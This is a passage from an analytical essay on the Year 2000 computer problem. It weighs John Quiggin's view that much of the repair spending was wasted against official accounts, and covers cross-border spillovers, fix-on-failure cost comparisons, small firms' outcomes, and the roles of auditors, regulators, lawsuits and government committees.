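There is plenty of evidence that repairs in some countries helped others, though nobody measured how much. In an interview published in the US Department of State's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen said that manufacturers told customers that a product was fine, that the company would supply a correction (sometimes free), or that the product was too old and had to be replaced. A customer in Turin got the same answer as one in Texas. Customers still had to install the corrections, and the failures in Kazakhstan's government buildings show that some did not.

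Test results spread even more easily than corrections. Koskinen gave chemical plants as an example. In mid-1999 the American manufacturers' association and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure listing the systems at risk and how to fix them, and told plants without those systems that they were probably in good shape. A plant manager who read it could skip most of the investigation that earlier plants had paid for. British Telecommunications also shared its findings with telephone companies abroad, and the British government said this let them do the necessary work much faster. Action 2000, the British awareness agency, put its manuals online, and its website received about 3 million hits in the last three months of 1999, many from overseas.

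These accounts come from officials defending their own programmes. But the British report adds that developing countries themselves acknowledged they could not have made so much progress without the experience of countries that started early.

Rich countries gave more than $100 million in direct aid for Y2K projects, and the World Bank lent another $169 million. Both sums are tiny compared with what rich countries spent at home, so aid alone cannot explain why there were so few problems abroad.

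Late starters also paid less for the work they did themselves. By 1999 automated tools had cut the price of correcting a line of code to a few cents, so low spending is a poor guide to how much work a country did.

Multinational companies carried repairs across borders too. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated these companies, which repaired their foreign plants and pressed their host countries to get ready. Thomas saw some of this work himself. Deloitte had to hire an aircraft hangar and local hotels to house its consultants for General Motors' European operations. Such work could have made a country safer without any effort by its government.

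### Other reasons for the quiet abroad

The simplest explanation that doesn't involve help from abroad is that poorer countries had fewer computers that could fail. Koskinen said that most developing countries had automated power and telephone systems with analog controls, which used gauges instead of digital readouts and didn't use dates. According to The Independent, the authorities in Rome likewise argued that their city's backwardness was an asset.

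Before the rollover, the US Agency for International Development had rejected this reasoning. In the Senate committee's September 1999 report, excerpted in *U.S. Senate Y2K Report* (Apatow, 1999), the agency argued that developing countries were more vulnerable because they had less money and skill to repair failures. That is a sensible point about how long outages would last, but it mattered little because there were few outages.

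Low dependence explains Bulgaria and India well. It does much less to explain Italy.

Clock rollbacks are another explanation. The Senate committee reported that most repairs outside the United States were temporary rollbacks, but gave no count. If it was right, many countries that appeared to have done nothing had used this cheap method. This partly supports the sceptics' case, since a cheap repair was enough for many systems. But rollbacks suited isolated machines, which were more common in countries whose computers were less connected.

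Many operators abroad also switched to manual working or kept extra staff on duty over the rollover. The Senate committee thought this might have prevented failures by letting people deal with problems quickly. Italy took a similar precaution by halting trains, so that a signalling failure could not affect them. These precautions fit the sceptics' view better than their opponents admit. If a night of manual working was enough for a power company, much of its repair bill bought convenience. But the precautions would have done little for a pension system that miscalculated everyone's age in February.

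The last explanation is that the low spenders did more than anyone recorded. Koskinen recalled that about 120 countries attended the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, and that probably half of them were unsure what the problem was. By his account, 173 came in June 1999, and all of them knew they had work to do. The Senate committee believed that outsiders had underestimated the repairs made in the last two months of the year, and the Center noted that public reports were often weeks or months out of date. Quiggin disagrees about Eastern Europe. He thinks countries there made little or no extra effort in the second half of 1999, yet several Western governments quietly dropped their plans to evacuate diplomats. Neither side offers figures. Late repairs are plausible for a country like Italy, where companies had mainframes, staff and money, but much less so for Bulgaria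 at $2 a line.

### Quiggin's replies

Quiggin knew most of these explanations and rejected them. He first replies that low dependence on computers might explain low spending in very poor countries, but that this explanation is "absurd" for a country like Italy, where computers were widespread, though less so than in the United States. He is right that low dependence alone cannot explain Italy's spending. But his reply assumes that Italy left its computers unrepaired, and the evidence on its large companies suggests otherwise. Half the American spending per telephone line could have bought a lot of repairs at the lower prices of 1999. Italy still spent less than the United States, and some of that difference may well be American waste.

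He also argues that if old software was the danger, the least advanced countries should have suffered most, because they relied more on old mainframes and code from the 1970s and 1980s. But less advanced countries did not necessarily have older software. A country that bought its first computers in 1995 had less old code than an American insurer that had been adding to the same programs since 1968. Thomas and Koskinen both say the hardest work was in the large organisations of rich countries, where code had been piling up for decades.

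The reply is stronger for the former Soviet countries, whose industry had copied IBM's System/360 mainframes. These countries had old systems and little money and were not known for preparing well, yet they had little trouble. Rollback and manual working could explain this, since Soviet-era machines mostly did not exchange data with the rest of the world. The danger may also have been smaller than experts had feared. Nobody appears to have checked at Russian factories which explanation is right.

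Quiggin's best reply concerns countries that started late. The defenders say that countries like Italy could "piggyback" on American work, using information and tools that others had paid for. Quiggin first objects that this does not fit the official story, in which engineers had to check huge numbers of devices one by one. This is a fair criticism of the official story, because once testers had shown that one model of lift controller had no date fault, owners of the same model had little reason to test it again. Advice to check every device therefore became outdated as results came in. But the objection does not count against piggybacking, which depends on sharing such results.

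His second objection is that if piggybacking worked, Australia should have done it too. Whether Australia could have done so depends on how many other countries were also waiting. In the two-country example, each country would prefer the other to pay for the correction. If both wait, nobody writes it and each loses $100 million. Koskinen thought that if everybody had waited until early 1999, the major banks and similar institutions would never have finished. The American government started in 1995 and was still working as fast as it could in mid-1999. The cheap tools existed because early starters had created a market for them.

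So not every country could have waited. Australia perhaps could have waited on its own, since it was a small part of the world's computer market and American companies would have corrected their products anyway. For packaged software and standard equipment, Quiggin's advice looks good in hindsight.

Two things limit the case for waiting. Australian banks and government departments also ran their own programs, which Americans would not fix for them, and projects on that scale took years. And although waiting turned out to be cheaper, forecasters in 1996 expected repairs to become more expensive, so a government that planned to wait would have been betting against them. A more careful version of Quiggin's advice would have been to start early on software written in-house and to leave purchased equipment until manufacturers and other countries had reported their tests.

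Guenier agreed with the sceptics that companies had perhaps spent too much, because it is unusual for so many large projects to go so well, and that the threat might have been smaller than it seemed. But he maintained that those who did little and escaped "were lucky", like a homeowner without insurance whose house does not burn down. This analogy assumes that doing little was a real risk, which is the point in dispute.

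### What would separate the explanations

Each of these explanations predicts low spending and few large failures, so national totals are not enough to tell them apart. Records of individual systems could be enough, because the explanations differ in what they predict about which systems kept working and why.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Low spenders had fewer computers | The same failure rate per date-dependent system, with fewer such systems |
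| Corrections came from abroad | Bought-in software works; home-made software fails unless somebody at home repaired it |
| Late repairs went unrecorded | Invoices, staff hours and software changes from the last months of 1999 |
| Clock rollback | Machines still set to 1972, or to another false year, in January 2000 |
| Manual working | Faults in the operators' logs that the public never noticed |
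| The danger was small | Home-made software that nobody repaired or rolled back still works, or staff soon fix it |

The most informative cases would be locally written business programs in countries such as Italy and Russia, because no foreign supplier could have corrected them. A random sample of these programs, taken in early 2000, would have given the sceptics strong evidence if the unrepaired ones had worked, or had failed and been running again within a day. It would have given the defenders equally strong evidence if the only programs still working were ones that somebody had repaired or rolled back. Investigators would also have needed to check for wrong figures, since a payroll program can underpay people without any outward sign of failure.

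Nobody had done this by February 2004, when Quiggin wrote that there had been no serious evaluation after the event. The Center hoped its final report would provide a framework for future research, but the Center's index relates spending to telephones and leaves out failures. Thomas was still relying on that index in 2017. IDC's estimate of American waste rests on the same kind of comparison as the sceptics' argument, so it has the same weakness.

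A statistical study of the 50 countries could use spending and telephones per head to explain the number of failures in each. But the official failure counts are unreliable, and better counts would not remove the effect of one country's repairs on another's failures. If the study found that spending made no difference to failures, the money might have been wasted, or American and British repairs might have protected everybody.

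## Would repairing only what broke have been enough?

Countries could wait for others to make the repairs, and a single firm or ministry could also wait and repair a system only if it broke. This policy is called fix on failure. Quiggin argues that it would have suited the vast majority of systems in large companies and government agencies, as well as small firms. He would have repaired in advance only a few "mission-critical" systems that must respond continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system.

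### The argument for waiting

Quiggin starts from the fact that software errors are routine. Offices had lived with unreliable computers for decades, and "the computer is down" was a stock excuse. He reckons every leap year since the early 1960s had produced wrong dates, which staff corrected by hand, and that these errors must have been minor because nobody publicised them. That is an argument from silence, and the leap-year fault that stopped the aluminium plant on the last day of 1996 is a counterexample, since it damaged equipment. Still, such errors had recurred every four years without disrupting a whole economy.

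He says engineers already install independent backups or make equipment fail safely where a failure would be intolerable. Level-crossing barriers, for example, drop when the power goes off. He adds that a device whose clock resets whenever somebody changes the battery can hardly depend on the right date. These points explain well why so few simple controllers caused trouble. They apply less well to a payroll or pension system, which has no safe state to fail into and whose backup has the same fault if it runs the same program.

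Quiggin also expected failures to arrive gradually, which would give staff time to deal with each one. He used a Gartner estimate that 35 per cent of failures would come in 1999, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent during the rest of that year. This meant there would be a little less than twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. He knew of no critical failures in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also none.

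Zero is a fair best guess for the number of critical failures in 2000, but a 1999 without any could not rule out a few. Suppose a country was due to have five in 2000. The same split implies about 2.7 in 1999, and if failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none that year is *e* to the power of −2.7, or 7 per cent. If the country was due to have only two in 2000, the chance rises to about one in three. A 1999 without critical failures was therefore good evidence against dozens in 2000 but weak evidence against one or two.

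The programs that had to handle dates in 2000 early were also unrepresentative, because they worked with future dates, as budgets and card expiry checks do. A monitoring system that reads only today's date did not have to handle 2000 until midnight on 31 December 1999. And most large organisations were repairing their systems that year.

### Did the small firms prove the point?

Small firms are Quiggin's best evidence, because many of them did wait. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, the White House body that Koskinen chaired, tried to explain in its final report why so few of them had trouble. In the passage that Quiggin quotes, the Council said that firms tend not to report problems they can fix quickly. More than 70 per cent of companies surveyed had had Y2K glitches before the rollover, and the public had heard of almost none. The Council took this to show that most such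 problems "could be fixed without people being inconvenienced". It could not tell how many small businesses had had difficulties, because there were over 23 million of them and they did not report to it regularly.

Quiggin reads this as a concession, because if small firms fixed their faults before anyone noticed, then fix on failure worked. Twenty-five years after the rollover, he wrote that the American report had concluded that fix on failure was the right approach for small businesses. The passage he quotes does not go that far. The 70 per cent figure is similar to Cap Gemini's result for large companies, but those companies had repair teams at work, and a shop with no programmer may take longer to fix a fault.

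Small firms' plans, and what then happened to those firms, are better evidence. In October 1998 William Dennis, a researcher at the National Federation of Independent Business, the largest American small-business organisation, described a survey from that spring in testimony printed in the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999). A fifth of small employers did not know about the problem, a fifth were acting on it, a fifth planned to act, and two-fifths knew about it and planned to do nothing. Dennis counted about 330,000 firms that planned to do nothing and would lose at least 85 per cent of their sales or production without their computers. If their computers failed, those firms would have to close until somebody repaired the machines.

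A year later many small firms were still waiting. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K*, the federation's October 1999 survey found that more than half of small firms with some exposure planned to ignore the threat. That was up to 1.5 million employers, more than in April. Of the $500 million the government had set aside for loans to help small firms, $495 million was unused.

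Very little happened to these small firms. Hoover (2000), in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble*, reported that a federal help centre for small firms took about 40 calls on 3 January, no more than on the days before the rollover. Callers described problems such as corrupted spreadsheets, but none said they could not ship goods or pay staff. The Small Business Administration, a government agency, told Hoover that it had found only minor glitches. The Los Angeles Times' *Year 2000 Bug Triggers Few Disruptions* gave a slightly worse account of the same day, in which the agency's officials reported a number of problems. If hundreds of thousands of businesses had closed, it would have been obvious.

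The test was smaller than the figure of 23 million suggests, because it covered at most the 1.5 million employers who said they would do nothing. Firms with more at stake were more likely to have prepared. CNNfn's *Small biz not bugged by Y2K* (1999) reported that most of the more than 400 executives surveyed at companies with sales of $1 million to $5 million said they were ready. The UK Government reported that 86 per cent of small and medium-sized firms were ready, although it was judging its own campaign.

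Waiting was a sensible choice for some owners, either because a supplier had already dealt with the problem or because a crash would do them little harm. Harry Strothkamp, who ran a paint shop in Missouri, told The Christian Science Monitor that Y2K was "a lot of malarkey". But he paid a monthly fee to a software company, which had installed a new system a couple of months earlier and told him it was compliant. Bill Pieper, who sold furniture in St Louis, had done nothing beyond getting assurances about his computer and software. If everything crashed, he would have to count his stock by hand, which he planned to do in February anyway.

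Preparing could even be riskier than repairing only what broke. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the Pacific Northwest, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other hardware and then filed for bankruptcy protection. The company blamed both slow sales and unexpected Y2K costs, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

### What waiting costs

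An example with invented numbers shows when it is cheaper to repair a system only after it fails. Repairing the system in advance costs $100,000, and without the repair it has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, the owner pays for the damage and the same repair. The table also includes a third policy, testing the system for $10,000 and repairing it only if it fails the test.

| Policy | Average cost if a failure does $20,000 of damage | Average cost if a failure does $2 million of damage |
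|---|---|---|
| Repair in advance | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Wait | 10% × ($20,000 + $100,000) = $12,000 | 10% × ($2,000,000 + $100,000) = $210,000 |
| Test, then repair if needed | $10,000 + 10% × $100,000 = $20,000 | $20,000 |

In the $20,000 case, a firm gets help the same day, and in the $2 million case, it waits weeks. Repairing only what broke costs about an eighth as much as advance repair in the first case and twice as much in the second. The two policies cost the same when the damage is $900,000.

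In general, if *p* is the chance of failure, *D* the damage and *R* the price of the repair, waiting is cheaper than advance repair when

*p* × (*D* + *R*) < *R*

A higher price for emergency repairs makes little difference. If programmers charged triple in January 2000, waiting would cost only $32,000 on average in the first case, and advance repair would become the better choice only if they charged almost ten times the normal price. The chance of failure matters much more. Los Angeles County thought 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped. If the chance of failure is that high, advance repair is the better choice once the damage exceeds about $67,000.

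Testing looks best when a failure is expensive, but $10,000 per test is optimistic, because GAO expected testing to take a large share of a repair budget. Even at $50,000 per test, the average cost would be $60,000, still less than repairing everything. These figures are valid only if the test catches the fault.

Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, is a real example. The UK Government says the agency spent £30 million on Y2K and that dealing with a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to ten times as much. At £300 million, the spending was worthwhile if the chance of that failure without the repairs was above 10 per cent. At £100 million, the chance had to be above 30 per cent. A failure would also have cut the daily flow of tax by £10 million to £15 million, but the government would have collected most of that money later.

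### When everybody waits at once

The damage in the example depends on how quickly help arrives, which a single firm cannot control. Dennis warned that consultants were "tied up with the large corporations" and that a small firm that found one would pay heavily. Other experts expected delays of months. By 1998 the shortage had already reached Tillamook, a farmer-owned cheese co-operative on the Oregon coast with 400 employees and two computer staff. Tillamook told senators that it could not hire programmers because companies around Portland paid more and had hired most of the good ones.

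Koskinen, by contrast, said in his interview with the US Department of State that the shortage "never turned up". Programmers found faster methods, and those who finished one system moved on to the next. Both accounts can be true, since a cheese maker on the coast may struggle to hire programmers while the country as a whole copes. But Koskinen was describing work that organisations had spread over several years. If the large organisations had all waited, programmers would have faced all their failures within a few months.

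Some repairs in January 2000 took hours and others took weeks, even though thousands of technicians were on standby with little to do. Godiva Chocolates lost all its systems, including the cash registers in its New York shop, and had them back within three hours. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch computers and worked by hand until 19 January. Small firms that had waited also benefited from the spare technicians, who were available because large firms had made their repairs in advance.

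Fix on failure also depends on somebody noticing the failure. When they do, the breakdown helps by showing the programmer where to look. But some programs kept running and gave wrong answers, as the Down's syndrome screening system did. The Senate committee's list includes a bone-density device at Tokushima University in Japan that miscalculated patients' ages. In Richland, Mississippi, the police sent hundreds of letters demanding payment of traffic fines, some of which people had already paid.

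Quiggin replied to readers of his later article that tax and similar calculations go wrong all the time for all kinds of reasons, and that people mostly fix them afterwards. Fixing errors afterwards works for the traffic fines, because a driver who has already paid will complain, but not for a medical risk estimate, because the patient cannot know what the answer should have been.

Some harm also remains after the repair. One of those readers, who said they worked on laboratory software in the late 1990s, pointed out that a laboratory that stops for a few days faces a backlog, while blood samples spoil and urgent tests cannot wait. Anderson described a medical practice which found that losing its drug supplies for a month or two might lead to twenty deaths. It increased many prescriptions from 30 days' supply to 90, but if every practice had done so, stocks would have run out. A central court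 in Bari, Italy, reportedly erased its 1999 data by accident at the rollover, and it could restore only the files it had backed up.

### Banks and hospitals are not paint shops

Evidence from small firms shows that waiting is safe for an owner who runs a standard package, whose supplier has already corrected it, and who can work on paper for a week. Anderson's laboratory, for example, wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. Banks meet none of those conditions. InformIT, a publisher of computing books, published a contemporary estimate that a medium-sized bank had about 10 million lines of its own code, which would cost some $15 million to repair. At 60 lines an hour, the pace Union Pacific planned for, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 people for a year. A bank that waited for a failure could have corrected only the faulty lines, but its programmers would have had to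 find them while customers were locked out of their accounts.

Anderson had worked on recovery plans for banks and stock markets, and he thought some of their essential systems might fail in ways nobody could fix quickly. Regulators usually rescue a failed bank by having a stronger one take it over, but he thought that would be much harder if the failed bank's computers no longer worked. Some banks did survive the Bishopsgate bomb despite losing access to their data for days, because their main and backup sites were both inside the police cordon. But the bomb had not damaged their programs, which they could run again on other machines, whereas a bank with a date fault would have found the same fault on its backup.

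Hospitals fall in between. Manufacturers corrected most of the expensive equipment, as they did for small firms. But nine hospitals shared the faulty screening system, so using the same software as others did not protect them.

Quiggin's exception for critical systems is therefore too narrow. It covers systems that must respond continuously, but banks and governments run payrolls, benefits and account updates in overnight batches. Test results such as Los Angeles County's suggest that these batch systems were the most likely to stop. It would be better to ask how long the owner can manage without a system, and whether anybody would notice a wrong answer. In reply to his readers, Quiggin described the exception more broadly, as "mission-critical systems reliant on getting correct dates", and accepted that the repair effort was a success for programmers working on such systems in big organisations.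 On that version, he and Koskinen disagree mainly about how many systems were critical.

### What a careful official knew

People often judge the spending ex post, using what everyone learned from the quiet January. An ex ante judgement uses only what a decision-maker could have known beforehand. A $100,000 repair to a system that would have worked anyway was wasted ex post, but may have been sensible ex ante. Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted ex post, and that the spending was also a mistake ex ante, because the evidence was sufficient by early 1999 and "clearly decisive by mid-1999". The Senate committee defended the spending only ex ante.

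For an official in 1996, the best policy was to start work on in-house software and wait on equipment, the policy that would have suited Australia. Waiting is most useful when new information will arrive in time to act on it, but nobody else was going to test a ministry's own pension program.

Early 1998 was the time of greatest uncertainty. Koskinen, who took over the White House effort that February, asked chip makers, power companies and telephone companies how many embedded systems would fail, and none of them knew. The Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem* noted that most managers and officials now believed the fault was difficult and slow to correct. Anderson found that his local water company was spending some £30 million, while a similar one in the north of England was spending about one per cent of that. He doubted that their systems could differ so much,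 which suggested that somebody was badly wrong. An official who saw this should have paid for shared tests of common equipment. Britain's Medical Devices Agency had instead refused to run a clearing house for test results, because it could not verify them, and hospitals across the country wrote separately to the same suppliers.

By the middle of 1999, the case for checking every device had become weak. Testers had cleared the lifts, American chemical plants had a short list of systems to check, and Anderson had his survey. The dates that commentators had feared, such as 1 January 1999, were passing without incident. But the Senate committee did not receive the very low estimate for faulty chips until the last quarter of the year, so "decisive" is too strong a word for the evidence, even for equipment. The evidence was less reassuring for large business systems. Route Fifty's *Government nearly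 ready for 2000, administration says* (1999) reported that by 15 October federal agencies had finished testing with outside partners for only 17 of 43 high-impact programmes, and that only half of 2,700 emergency call centres were ready.

From the middle of 1999, less should therefore have been spent on equipment checks, campaigns aimed at small firms, and letters asking suppliers for assurances that the suppliers' lawyers would not let them give. Spending on unfinished critical software should have been kept up, because abandoning a half-converted system would have left old and new date formats side by side.

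Stopping repairs in 1999 could have saved at most about 30 per cent of the cost. IDC estimated that the United States spent $28.9 billion in 1999, and its totals imply about $5 billion in 2000, out of $114 billion for the whole effort. Stopping all work in January 1999 would have saved both amounts. Stopping at the end of June would have saved roughly $20 billion, or about 17 per cent, if spending was steady through the year. So even if Quiggin is right about what officials should have seen in 1999, it was too late by then to avoid most of the cost. To argue that they should have avoided it, he has to show that waiting was already the better choice in 1996 or 1997, which is harder.

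### Repair the critical systems and wait on the rest

Quiggin recommended a vigorous effort on mission-critical systems and "a general policy of watchfulness" for everything else, which is more moderate than the phrase "fix on failure" suggests. Official advice was sometimes close to this. Koskinen worried about organisations that planned to fix problems as they occurred, but he says he told developing countries and small American firms that they need not buy everything new, and that they should use the available information, find out what was at risk and deal with that.

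Large organisations also sorted their systems by importance, as GAO recommended. The retailer Sears classed 82 per cent of its business partners, mostly small firms, as non-critical, according to the Senate committee. Britain's defence ministry found more than 30,000 vulnerable systems and judged about 1,700 of them critical to its work. The label seems to have been applied more loosely elsewhere, since the British government says it had to check more than 300,000 "critical" systems. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports and had no date-critical systems, recalls that the recommended checks included the microwave ovens.

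The United States as a whole ended up fairly close to the middle position, though nobody had planned it. Banks, telephone companies and federal agencies repaired their main systems, while more than a million small firms waited. The largest departure was in big organisations, which also repaired or replaced many systems they could have managed without for a week. Nobody recorded how much that extra work cost, so we cannot say how much a stricter policy would have saved.

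Some large organisations postponed repairs to less important systems, and the Senate committee expected the remaining trouble to be wrong quarter-end or year-end reports from uncorrected software. Gartner thought that problems would peak in mid-2000 and that some would last into 2003. Quiggin says that date problems remained absent as the year went on, and that governments closed programmes within months that they had meant to run for years. Small errors may have gone uncounted, but nothing suggests that postponing those repairs was a serious mistake.

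## Why was this warning acted on?

In 1993 Peter de Jager wrote in Computerworld that when he asked audiences of computer professionals who was working on the date problem, he was "facing an enlightened group" if one in ten answered (quoted in Slate, 2009). Many technicians knew about the fault by then. Bank of America had offered a plaque in the 1980s to the first employee to find a year 2000 problem, but it did not start correcting its own programs until 1996, according to *Distributing liability* (Mulvin, 2020), a history of the legal battles over Y2K. In May 1995 a survey of 535 British organisations, quoted by Thomas, found that 70 per cent of computer managers were fully aware of the problem. Senior managers controlled the money, but only 15 per cent of them were fully aware, and 8 per cent of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

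Postponing the work also made some financial sense. Suppose a repair would cost $1 million in either 1985 or 1997. A firm earning 7 per cent a year on its money could set aside $444,000 in 1985 and have the full million by 1997. If there was an even chance that the firm would scrap the system before then, the expected cost of waiting fell to $222,000. These numbers are invented, but most managers in the 1980s faced this sort of choice, and few expected to be in the same job in 2000.

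The reasoning for waiting holds only while the time left is longer than the repair will take. Large organisations needed several years for repairs, so waiting became dangerous in the mid-1990s, when the big projects began. Much of the long neglect was therefore postponement. That excuses leaving old programs alone, but not building new systems with the same fault, as Anderson's bank did in 1986, when doing it properly would have cost much less than a later repair.

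### A date, a test and a repair

Nobody could move the Y2K deadline, whereas software projects usually run late because somebody can move theirs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center credited the "unyielding deadline" with giving the work clarity and urgency.

A sceptical manager could also see the fault by setting a clock forward, as Chrysler did at its Sterling Heights plant. Few warnings can be tested so directly, and the same test could show that equipment was sound.

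Each organisation could make its own repairs. A bank did not need a treaty or a new law to correct its programs, and it did not have to change what it sold. It also kept most of the benefit, although some went to others who used the same software.

In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) ask why companies and governments took Y2K so much more seriously than environmental dangers. They see the repairs as a case of the precautionary principle, acting against a possible danger before scientists are certain of its extent. They were surprised that the corporations and governments championing the repairs routinely opposed the same principle on global warming. They point out that Y2K would be over on a known day, and that the computer industry was used to constant upgrades. Davison told Slate that people had also never treated it as a moral issue: "It was always framed as a simple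 design error." Quiggin noticed the same inconsistency among self-described global warming sceptics. In *An echo of Y2K* (2009), on the blog Crooked Timber, he wrote that they had mostly gone along with the Y2K effort, and he asked readers for counterexamples.

Some of the Y2K work was more precautionary than the rest. In early 1998 nobody knew how many embedded chips would fail, so checking them was fully precautionary, while correcting a payroll program that had just failed a test was ordinary maintenance.

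### Auditors and regulators

An auditor approving a company's accounts has to consider whether it is a "going concern", able to stay in business for the foreseeable future. That was in doubt for a company that might be unable to send out bills in January 2000. By 1997, Thomas says, most audit firms had told their clients in writing that all critical systems would need certificates before the auditors could approve the accounts on a going-concern basis. In January 1998 a British minister, Ian McCartney, told Parliament that the government was encouraging the profession to consider its role (Hansard, 1998). The Auditing Practices Board then issued guidance, and White and Bonnar told company directors in the magazine Chartered Secretary that auditors might now question the going-concern assumption. Journal of Accountancy's *Y2K and the Going Concern* (1998) gave American auditors similar advice,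 warning that the problem might stop their clients "dead".

These letters reached directors, who could not ignore a threat to the annual accounts as they could a memo from the computer department. But auditors mostly asked questions and did not test anything themselves. Accountancy Age's *2000 isn't auditors' problem* (1997) reports that when British accountants published guidance in October 1997, the UK Shareholders Association wanted auditors to investigate clients' systems instead of relying on directors' statements, and that Taskforce 2000 was also disappointed. It is unclear whether any auditor carried out the threat to the accounts.

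The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, pushed companies to disclose their Year 2000 problems. Its staff searched company filings for the phrase "Year 2000" and found it in 10 per cent of annual reports from the first four months of 1997. The phrase appeared in 25 per cent of quarterly reports after the staff issued guidance that October, and in 70 per cent of annual reports after they made the guidance more specific in January 1998. Some of that rise would have happened anyway because the subject was in the news, and a company could mention the problem without fixing it. The staff also read the filings of 1,023 companies and found many too vague to be useful.

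The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues* therefore set a stricter test in August 1998. A company had to report on Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the consequences would be material "without taking into account the company's efforts to avoid those consequences". Managers had to consider what would happen if they did nothing, and companies that met either condition had to publish their state of readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans.

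In October 1998 the SEC charged 37 brokerage firms with failing to file a form about their preparations. Nineteen settled immediately and paid a total of $235,000, which was small compared with the cost of a repair project, but the case put their names in a press release. Brokers then had until 31 August 1999 to get their critical systems ready. According to the SEC, 23 brokers and one other firm missed that date, but all 24 had certified by the final deadline in mid-November that they were ready.

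Bank regulators had more power because they could send in examiners. The FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, reviewed all 6,034 banks it supervised. It rated 5,296 satisfactory, 695 in need of improvement and 43 unsatisfactory, and it inspected the unsatisfactory banks at least every three months. In October 1998 the regulators replaced advice with orders. Mondaq (1999), a legal commentary site, wrote that "the 'should's' have become 'shall's.'" A bank that failed to produce or follow a repair plan now risked fines and a cease-and-desist order. That December the Federal Reserve issued such an order against a bank in Tucumcari, New Mexico, according to Mondaq's *year 2000 bank examinations the regulators have arrived*. By the end of June 1999, regulators had given their top rating to 99 per cent of federally insured institutions.

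Regulators probably did not prompt the largest institutions to start the work. The New York Stock Exchange finished its seven-year project in 1996, so it must have begun around 1989, long before any of these rules. The rules got the attention of boards that had left the matter to technicians, and they hurried the stragglers. The Senate committee thought its own letters to companies had helped get boards involved, and it called the handover from technical staff to top management a crucial factor in the outcome. The committee was praising its own work, but the British survey from 1995 supports the idea that senior managers were the obstacle.

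### Customers, insurers and lawsuits

Companies also put pressure on each other. Visa told its member banks it would charge them between £600 and £100,000 a month, depending on their volume of business, until their terminals accepted cards expiring in 2000. Telephone companies assessed the power industry, banks assessed the telephone companies, and power companies assessed both. Trade associations published the results, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem thought this gave companies a reason not to be "the last across the finish line".

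In July 1997 Produce Palace, a grocery shop in Michigan, filed the first Y2K lawsuit. It sued TEC America, the maker of its new cash registers, because they could crash for up to five hours after reading a card that expired after 1999. TEC replied that it had no contract with the shop. A judge dismissed several of the claims, but the parties settled for $250,000, of which TEC paid $240,000 and the registers' installer paid the rest. Mulvin counts at least sixteen Y2K suits by September 1998. Shareholders filed some of them, saying companies had exaggerated how much Y2K work they could win.

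Estimates of the possible damages rested on little evidence. Gartner predicted as much as $1 trillion, and its analyst Lou Marcoccio said he had seen figures of $3 trillion, adding, "Nobody really knows." By mid-1999 people in the insurance industry were dismissing most such projections as speculation, according to the Society of Actuaries' *The Untold Story of Risk and Insurance*. But insurers had taken the risk seriously enough to exclude it from their policies. One proposed clause was so broad that it could have excluded any computer fault involving a date. Firms that could not insure against Y2K losses had another reason to prevent them.

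Fear of lawsuits also slowed the repairs. A company that had tested a product could help others by publishing the result, but a mistaken statement might later be used against it in court, so its lawyers preferred that it say nothing.

### Committees, councils and two laws

| Body | Began | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee under Stephen Horn | First hearing in 1996 | Graded federal agencies every quarter |
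| Taskforce 2000, Britain | July 1996 | Raised awareness in private companies |
| Action 2000, Britain | After the 1997 election | Did similar work with government money: £1 million at first, later £17 million |
| President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion | February 1998 | Ran more than 20 working groups, each led by a federal agency and including trade associations |
| Senate special committee | April 1998 | Held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters |
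| International Y2K Cooperation Center | February 1999 | Linked coordinators from over 170 countries through bulletins and 45 regional conferences |

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan did much to get Washington's attention. In 1996 he commissioned a study from the Congressional Research Service, found the results alarming, and wrote to President Clinton suggesting that the president might want to put the military in charge. Clinton instead set up the Council in February 1998 under John Koskinen, who had no authority over private companies and worked mainly by bringing them together. According to Loeb, several witnesses at the 1996 House hearing had already described Y2K as an infrastructure problem. That made it a concern for people who had never thought about computers and explains why the Council had working groups for electricity, airlines and oil.

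Hardly any of these bodies could order a private firm to repair anything. The Senate committee thought there was too little time for new rules, except in industries such as banking that the government already regulated closely. The bodies relied on publicity, shared information and money for the government's own systems, for which Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds. They also started late. Koskinen's Council had 23 months before 2000 and the international center had less than eleven, so neither can explain why big companies began repairs in 1995 or 1996. The center's best claim is that it helped late starters catch up. The World Bank paid for it and the United Nations lent its name, but it was not formally part of either, and it thought this had saved it from delays.

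In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which limited the liability of companies that published information about their systems in good faith and eased their fear that sharing that information with competitors would break antitrust law.

The Y2K Act of July 1999 was much more contentious. It gave companies 90 days to fix a fault before a customer could sue, limited punitive damages against small firms, and generally made each defendant pay only for its own share of the harm. The US Chamber of Commerce and about ninety industry representatives had drafted the demands behind it. Trial lawyers and consumer groups replied that the threat of lawsuits kept companies vigilant, and the president of the trial lawyers' association said the bill would discourage repairs. Senator Bennett of the Senate committee had also worried about this. He said, in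 remarks kept on file by the Alaska Legislature, that Congress could not pass anything businesses might treat as an excuse to stop work. Clinton threatened to veto the bill but then signed it. Mulvin sees the episode largely as the two parties competing for the technology industry's support.

The Y2K Act is a poor test of whether lawsuits drove the repairs, because by July 1999 most large organisations had paid for most of the work.

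### Quiggin's account: all the blame on one side

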